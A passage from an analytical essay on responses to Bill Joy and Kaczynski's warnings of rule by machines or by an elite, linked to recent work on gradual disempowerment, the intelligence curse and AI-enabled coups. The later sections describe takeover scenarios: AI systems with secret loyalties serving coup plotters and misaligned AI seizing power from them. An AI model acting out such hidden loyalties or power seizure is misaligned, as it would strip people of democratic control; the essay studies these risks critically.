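The new argument relies heavily on natural selection. Selection is severe when there are many competitors and the losers die out quickly. A world with a few giant governments and companies might have few such contests, and the winners could keep some humans despite the resources they use. Kaczynski cites an estimate that 99.9 per cent of all species are extinct, but that covers the whole history of life. To shorten the timescale, he argues that rapid environmental change speeds up extinction, though he admits in a footnote that he has no explicit authority for this and relies mainly on common sense. His point about hybrids is more troubling, because it assumes little more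 than the rivals More himself describes, who won't hold back when others do. If people can become more productive by giving up some of their compassion, those whose rivals do so will be under pressure to follow.

### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against sceptics, but in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) he disagrees with him about how much to give up. Kaczynski would renounce all technology, and Joy would renounce certain fields. Kurzweil thinks that giving up even one field is too much. Nanotechnology, for instance, results from a trend towards smaller devices throughout industry, so there is no central project to cancel. Broad bans would also drive research underground, where no ethics or regulation would restrain it and terrorists might monopolise the expertise.

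Kurzweil instead proposes fine-grained relinquishment. Under guidelines from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology and studies its dangers, researchers would agree not to build devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Kurzweil also suggests banning devices that carry their own instructions for copying. In the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, a device would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server, which could block the request. This is impossible with ordinary living things, which carry their instructions in their DNA.

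The argument that a ban would drive research underground is strongest for work that a few people can do cheaply in a small laboratory, and weaker for work that needs a large factory or thousands of specialists, which are hard to hide. A ban can also be useful even if some people evade it. After the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo secretly made nerve gas and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, few people concluded that nerve gas should be legal.

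Kurzweil quotes paragraph 121 again in this article, attributing it to "one observer" and naming Kaczynski only afterwards, so this time the delay is clearly deliberate. He still agrees that the benefits and risks of technology are deeply entangled, yet his proposal requires people to separate some of them. He can hold both views if the knowledge is entangled but the products are not. For example, a chemist who understands fertiliser knows a good deal about explosives, but a government can ban bombs and still allow farming. This would be a good answer to paragraph 121, although Kurzweil doesn't give it.

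Kurzweil's proposal helps much less against rule by machines, because that danger does not come from any particular device. A fine-grained rule would have to cover decisions instead, and he doesn't suggest one. In a letter to *Wired*, he presents his rules as a way to gain time for defensive technologies. The letter is quoted in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post to the extropians' mailing list.

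The same post includes a reservation from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He liked the idea of choosing how fine-grained relinquishment should be, but added that kinds of relinquishment "that require nonrelinquished enforcement are probably bad." For example, if inspectors could find hidden nanomachines only by using better nanomachines, they would have to keep the technology they denied to everyone else. Even Kurzweil's milder scheme has some of this problem, because somebody would have to run the central server, and he also wants regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance.

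### Whether enforcement would create an elite

Within days of reading Joy's essay, Peter Trei, who worked at the computer security company RSA, wrote about it to two mailing lists on cryptography and privacy. In *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* (Trei, 2000), he urged readers to take Joy seriously, since he was not "a nut". But he called the essay "manna from heaven" for anyone who wanted to centralise control over people, and predicted that opponents of privacy and anonymity would cite it.

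In *Joy, to the World*, Virginia Postrel, editor-at-large of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that verifying relinquishment would require constant surveillance of every garage, basement and bathroom on the planet, because Joy himself said that almost anyone would be able to use the new technologies. She accused him of imagining the world as a small technological elite whose members can get together and agree on what to do. George Gilder and Richard Vigilante objected to leaving dangerous technology to a small elite of government scientists. Max More expected relinquishment to end in authoritarian control and still fail, but left that argument for a separate response.

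This objection bears directly on rule by an elite, although the critics direct it at Joy. Postrel summarizes the Unabomber's scenario as one in which we become so dependent on robots that we "essentially bore ourselves to death", which leaves out both the loss of control and the elite. If she had discussed paragraph 174, she could have argued that Joy was proposing to prevent one of Kaczynski's outcomes by bringing about the other.

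Joy had conceded part of this in advance. He expected "strong resistance to this loss of privacy and freedom of action", but thought verification was difficult, not impossible. His best evidence is the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which he attributes to a fear that they would take great effort to invent but would then be easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy. This partly answers More, because a country with such a motive can stop without waiting for six billion people to agree. The example applies less well to technologies that also cure diseases and earn money.

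The biological weapons ban is a poor model for enforcement, though. The 1972 convention set up no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. The chemical weapons treaty of 1993 is a better precedent. Its inspectors visit commercial factories as well as military sites, and they have not become a ruling elite, because the member states appoint and pay them and they don't need chemical weapons to do their job. So enforcement need not concentrate power, at least where the forbidden work needs large premises and the inspectors can do without the forbidden technology. But Joy feared technologies that need only knowledge, and Postrel's objection about bathrooms is a fair one for those.

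Other critics of Joy exaggerated the case against controls. One extropian, in *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000), quoted a writer who thought that bans on research would need a global police state "even to fail plausibly". As an example, the writer blamed an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets for the fact that German missiles later hit London "rather than the other way around". But the German army developed the V-2 rocket, and a ban on private experiments left the British army free to do the same.

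Joy could also reply that surveillance is not the only threat to liberty. In remarks quoted alongside the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he says that the new technologies threaten individual liberties by giving other individuals so much power. This is a reasonable point, because if one person killed a city's population with a home-made plague, governments would probably impose more surveillance than Joy asked for.

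Jamais Cascio, a writer on the future who debated Joy in April 2000, proposed a way to avoid both dangers. *Open the Future* (Cascio, 2004) argues that restricting powerful technologies to an elite would be a tragic mistake, and that researchers should publish how the technologies work. A few people would misuse the knowledge, but millions could look for flaws and work on defences, as programmers do with open-source software. He imagines air monitors that send their data to millions of home computers, which search it for signs of a biological attack.

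Openness would make it harder for an elite to keep secrets. But the elite in paragraph 174 controls large systems of machines, and people can read the plans of a power station without having any say in who runs it. The comparison with software is also risky, because a programmer can send out a correction in hours, while a new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before anyone can use it.

### The letters to *Wired*

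*Wired* printed about ten pages of responses from 85 readers in its July 2000 issue. The extropian who described them in *Responses to Joy in Wired* had expected the magazine's optimistic readers to "rake Joy over the coals", as the mailing list had done. He was disappointed that most were favourable to Joy and that many shared the forebodings of Joy and the Unabomber. Even well-known advocates of technology praised Joy for speaking out. The novelist Bruce Sterling approved of Joy having his moral crisis before the technology arrived. Magazine editors choose which letters to print, so the printed letters are weak evidence of what readers in general thought, but they show that the extropians did not speak for everyone who liked technology.

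Two of the letters address the passage more directly. George Dyson, a historian of technology, wrote that what the Kaczynskis fear has already happened. If he was right, the machine case describes the present, and giving up future research would come too late to prevent it. But Kurzweil's distinction applies here, since people in 2000 depended on machines that were not yet intelligent enough to run society. David Morton wrote that Joy belonged to the elite he was worried about. This proves nothing as a remark about Joy's character, but it raises a fair question about who would draw up the list of forbidden research. The most likely candidates are people like Joy, because few others would understand the research.

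In *Letters to the Editor*, Jim Davies questions whether the machines will arrive at all. He argues that faster computers won't bring intelligent robots by 2030, because a poor understanding of intelligence holds AI back. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos had similar doubts. In excerpts that the Foresight Institute published, he says that people cannot even agree whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge future inventions. He would wait until the fears rested on more than imagination. Waiting is sensible if people can change course later, but Kaczynski denies that they can, also using the car as his example.

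### The social forces that Joy left out

John Seely Brown, the former head of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and the historian Paul Duguid thought that Joy had looked at technology in isolation. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) call this tunnel vision, in which forecasters extend a technical trend and forget the courts, governments, protesters and markets that redirect it. In 1974 nuclear experts predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but European regulators, Indian protesters and wary shoppers stopped many of them.

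They also doubted that robots would be a threat, writing that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities, linguistic competence or common sense of a five-year-old. At a robotics conference in 2000, experts rated the chance that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale of zero to five. Machines now learn and converse well enough that neither judgement is very reassuring.

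The argument about society doesn't depend on those doubts. Europeans turned down crops that farmers elsewhere found profitable, which counts against the step in the machine case where people hand over a decision whenever a machine makes it better. But Europeans had not come to depend on those crops. Germany is a harder test, because it got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010 and closed its last reactors in 2023. It could do so because other power stations supplied the electricity. That suggests societies can reverse a decision they have come to rely on if they keep an alternative.

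Brown and Duguid also offer a reason to resist the elite case. They argue that overestimating a threat can be as harmful as underestimating it, because frightened people start to treat civil liberties as a luxury. Their example is the economist Thomas Malthus, who calculated that by 2000 population would have grown 256-fold and food production only nine-fold. Population grew about six-fold, but his forecast had helped to justify harsh treatment of the English poor.

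Brown and Duguid want new institutions rather than emergency powers. They point to the early twentieth century, when Americans responded to industrial upheaval with antitrust laws, trade unions and civil rights organisations, and to the agencies governments set up to control nuclear energy. These examples show that control of a powerful technology doesn't have to remain with the people who build it. But the unions got much of their power from workers' ability to strike, and Brown and Duguid don't say what would replace strikes if machines did all the work.

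## How AI-risk writers and accelerationists use the argument now

The technologists who answered Joy in 2000 could treat Kaczynski's postulate, that machines will do all things better than people, as science fiction, but that is harder now. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The political theorist Paul Sagar reports in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism* (2026) that one of Kaczynski's letters then went viral because in it he predicted that AI would end human-centred mathematics.

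The evaluator METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. These are largely software tasks with easily checked answers, unlike most of the work of running a country.

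Forecasters still think the postulate is decades from coming true. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). They answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and might give earlier dates now. The machine case doesn't require the full postulate, because people could lose control of the decisions that keep society running while they were still better than robots at physical work such as plumbing.

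### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by asking why society serves people as well as it does, a question Kaczynski doesn't ask. Part of their answer is that people steer it deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The part that is easier to overlook is that economies, states and cultures need people to function, so they suffer if they treat people too badly.

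Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove the need for ordinary people in business, government and culture without anyone planning it, a result they call gradual disempowerment. Companies cater to ordinary people because they have money to spend, and they have money because companies need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order, and even a harmful ideology needs followers healthy enough to spread it.

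Kaczynski thinks people will let machines decide because the results are better. Kulveit and colleagues emphasize competition more. A company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials may fall behind its rivals. This explanation doesn't depend on whose standards define "better", because a company can hand its decisions to machines and beat its competitors even if its customers end up worse off. The process can also begin before machines outperform everyone, since employers may choose an AI system that is slightly worse than a person but far cheaper.

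The two accounts differ most over why people could not reverse course. Kaczynski relies mainly on complexity, but people could still judge the results of a system too complex to understand and demand something different. Kulveit and colleagues also expect laws and markets to become too complex to follow, but they add that protest would lose its force. Workers whom nobody needs gain nothing by striking, and a government with automated police need not worry that they will side with the crowd. People might see clearly that things were going wrong and be unable to stop it. This is a better argument than Kaczynski's because it explains how dependence could turn into subjection.

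Kaczynski ends with the machines in control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think it possible that nobody would be. Each AI system could do what its owner asked while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people want. In the milder version, people stay rich and lose only their influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities, much as Moravec predicted.

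The best historical evidence for this mechanism comes from rentier states, which get much of their revenue from oil or other natural resources and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this lets such states be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. That suggests institutions can survive a windfall if they are already strong. But Norway still needs its people's work and taxes, so it doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that needed neither.

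*Gradual Disempowerment* also resembles Kaczynski's paragraph 171 in assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out this combination in its critique of gradual scenarios. People who were losing their jobs and influence might interrupt the progress while they could still vote and strike. Kulveit and colleagues reply that growing wealth could hide the loss, and that companies would use their new money to sway governments and public opinion. They may be right about a society in which most people are getting richer, but the reply is less convincing if many people lose their incomes early on.

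Their remedies are nothing like Kaczynski's. They want researchers to measure human influence, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They want governments to require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems can own, and tax AI revenue. They also suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests at machine speed. They admit that restrictions would mostly be stopgaps, that countries adopting them alone might fall behind, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Redistribution is also risky because it would make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Kaczynski would have seized on these admissions, but they show only that the problem is difficult, not that a collapse would be better.

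Kulveit and colleagues cite neither Kaczynski nor Joy. They discuss earlier work, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks and a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. They compare people in an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which resembles Kaczynski's "domestic animals". The likeness is no evidence that they took anything from him, because writers who think about competition and delegation can easily reach similar conclusions independently.

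Singularity Weblog's *Did the Unabomber See the Singularity Coming?* discusses the passage and quotes paragraph 173. It introduces the quotation as a warning that technological progress would lead to machines completely controlling society. That is stronger than Kaczynski's claim. He wrote that such a stage "may be reached" and gave rule by an elite as the alternative.

### When the powerful no longer need workers

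In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) also develop the elite case by comparing advanced AI to oil in rentier states. They argue that once AI does the work, states and companies will have no incentive to care about regular people.

Drago and Laine illustrate this with an AI system that does a junior employee's work 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better for $10,000 a year. The company first hires fewer juniors, then lays off the ones it has, and repeats this further up the hierarchy as AI improves. Eventually only the top executives remain, and in a few companies the board decides that AI runs the business better than they do and replaces them too. Drago and Laine call this last step their most speculative. It matters for Kaczynski's dilemma because it suggests that even an elite that wants to keep control may soon lose it if competitive pressure leads it to delegate to AI.

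Kaczynski never gave the elite much motive for harming people it no longer needed. Drago and Laine's argument doesn't require one, because neglect would be enough to cause harm, and neglect is more plausible than a plan to exterminate the masses. But their argument relies heavily on incentives. Governments pay for the care of dying patients who will never work again, which suggests that law and compassion also matter. Kaczynski later predicted that such care would end once nobody was useful.

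*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes a more sudden route to rule by a few. Coup plotters have always needed help from many others, some of whom may refuse. AI soldiers and officials loyal to a single leader could remove that obstacle. A developer might also build secret loyalties into systems that the army later used, or a small group might have sole access to the most capable AI.

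In paragraph 174, the elite already controls the large systems and only strengthens its control. A coup, by contrast, is an event that other people have a chance to prevent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outside experts to check those systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems. These measures are more specific than anything in *Gradual Disempowerment*, probably because a coup is easier to guard against than a gradual loss of control.

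A comment on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* connects the two halves of the dilemma. The commenter argues that people who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI (AI with aims its users don't share) to take power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. The commenter concedes that if the AI did hand power back to the plotters, that would be some evidence that it was doing as its users wished. The argument is speculative, but it supports the suspicion that rule by an elite is unstable and may end as rule by machines.

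Drago and Laine propose hardening the world against AI catastrophes, diffusing AI so that ordinary people control some of it, and strengthening democratic institutions. Hardening is partly meant to weaken the case for centralising control in the name of security. These remedies address both Joy's fear of extreme individuals and Kaczynski's fear of a tiny elite, provided the defences turn out safer than Joy expected. The opening chapters of *The Intelligence Curse* don't mention Kaczynski, but they link to *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI-enabled coups*.

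In *Progress versus Liberty*, a 1971 essay, Kaczynski predicted that a scientific, bureaucratic and business elite would wholly control intelligent computers and that the average person would have no access to them. He was wrong about access. By 1995 Kaczynski himself conceded that the average man could have a computer of his own, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. But access has not given users control, since someone who uses a chatbot every day has no say in how the company trains it or when the company withdraws it.

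### Jobs, regulation and the accelerationist reply

Accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and with few restraints, can draw on the reply to Kaczynski that Pessimists Archive published when he died in 2023. The newsletter pointed out that the unemployment he predicted had not arrived, and argued that technological stasis is almost never the answer. It also argued that "over-regulating" AI would almost certainly increase any risk of an elite controlling powerful AI.

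The claim about jobs still holds, and the figures so far do not amount to mass unemployment. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, little more than one American job in a thousand. But if Drago and Laine are right, companies will stop hiring before they dismiss many people, so layoffs are a late sign. American hiring had stalled by November, although hiring can stall for many reasons. Call centres may be an early case. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak.

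The claim about regulation is harder to assess, partly because the word "over-regulating" assumes that the rules are excessive. Some rules would protect the largest companies, such as a licence that only they could afford. Others apply only to those companies, such as New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. It makes AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). That seems unlikely to strengthen an elite against its smaller rivals.

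The newsletter's suspicion is still reasonable, because some of the largest companies are asking for regulation. Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government intervention and a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported pacing development. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called a later version of Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". A slowdown could help companies that are already ahead. But Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories, with their own offices, badges and company laptops, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this. Such evaluators make it harder for a company to abuse its power, at least if they are free to report what they find. Whether regulation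 strengthens an elite therefore depends mainly on who does the inspecting and whether smaller developers can comply.

A comment below the Pessimists Archive article questions whether people must choose between stasis and progress. Its writer suggests pausing AI until safety research catches up, while continuing work on fusion reactors and organ printing. Kaczynski ruled out such selective development in paragraph 121 of his manifesto. The cautious people whom accelerationists accuse of following Kaczynski therefore reject one of his main premises.

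### Guilt by association

Pessimists Archive wrote that Kaczynski "amplifies" AI doomerism. Sagar writes that if a worldview is "only a few premises away" from the Unabomber's, "something has gone seriously wrong". His main example is Luigi Mangione, who was charged with killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. According to Sagar, Mangione had posted a review of Kaczynski's ideas online and complained in his journal that Kaczynski had killed indiscriminately instead of choosing his targets. Sagar concedes that probably nobody will ever know how much Kaczynski influenced Mangione.

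The charge resembles Fabulich's objection to Joy, and it has some force as a warning. But two people can share many premises and still be far apart. Two engineers who agree that a dam is about to burst may differ only over what is permissible in response, but that difference matters more than their agreement if one evacuates the valley and the other shoots the dam's owner.

Kaczynski's conclusion needs several premises that writers on AI risk don't share. As Moen notes in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, it depends on judging both of his predicted futures so bad that they are worth avoiding no matter what it takes. It also requires that reform is hopeless and that killing people is an acceptable means. Kulveit and colleagues say that intervention is still possible, and they propose taxes, oversight and better democratic procedures. Moen rejects Kaczynski's theory as a whole but thinks some of his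 worries deserve serious attention. Sagar's test would also apply to some technology enthusiasts, such as Kurzweil, who accepted paragraph 121's claim that the good parts of technology can't be separated from the bad. Anyone who wants to pause AI and keep other technology rejects that claim.

The danger of violence is still real. In *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, Jordyn Abrams calls Kaczynski the ideological forefather of modern anti-technology extremism. She distinguishes extremists whose whole aim is to destroy a technology or the industrial system from those who add hostility to technology to another cause, such as eco-fascism. She also accepts that legitimate grievances drive much of the hostility to AI. One study she cites found a "robust association" between fear of technology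 and support for political violence among American adults, but this doesn't show that the fear causes the support, since some people may be prone to both.

People who promote AI may also contribute to anti-tech extremism. Experts told Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. If so, writers who describe a danger and offer a peaceful remedy may do less harm than enthusiasts who insist that nobody can change the outcome. Kaczynski also argued from a claim of inevitability.

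### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing publicly about the machine case on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some people at Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against a loss of "agency and control".

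Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post that Castro quotes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

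Wang and Altman both warned about rule by machines. Keeping humans in charge would prevent that, but it would not settle which humans are in charge, and the heads of large AI companies are obvious candidates for the elite in paragraph 174. Amodei's answer covers more, because a democratic process is supposed to restrain a small group of people as well as a machine. He did not explain how voters would keep their power if nobody needed their work, which is the problem Kulveit, Drago and their colleagues raise.

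All three men rejected a deliberate surrender, but Kaczynski had predicted a gradual drift. Amodei distinguishes between AI that governs people and AI that carries out a task, such as driving a car. That distinction is harder to draw for an AI system that drafts a law or designs its own successor, and Castro observes that the industry finds the two roles increasingly difficult to separate. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude already wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September and was speeding up the development of the next model. Amodei has warned that this kind of self-improvement may need limits. Such limits would leave humans in control of at least one important decision if his competitors accepted them too.
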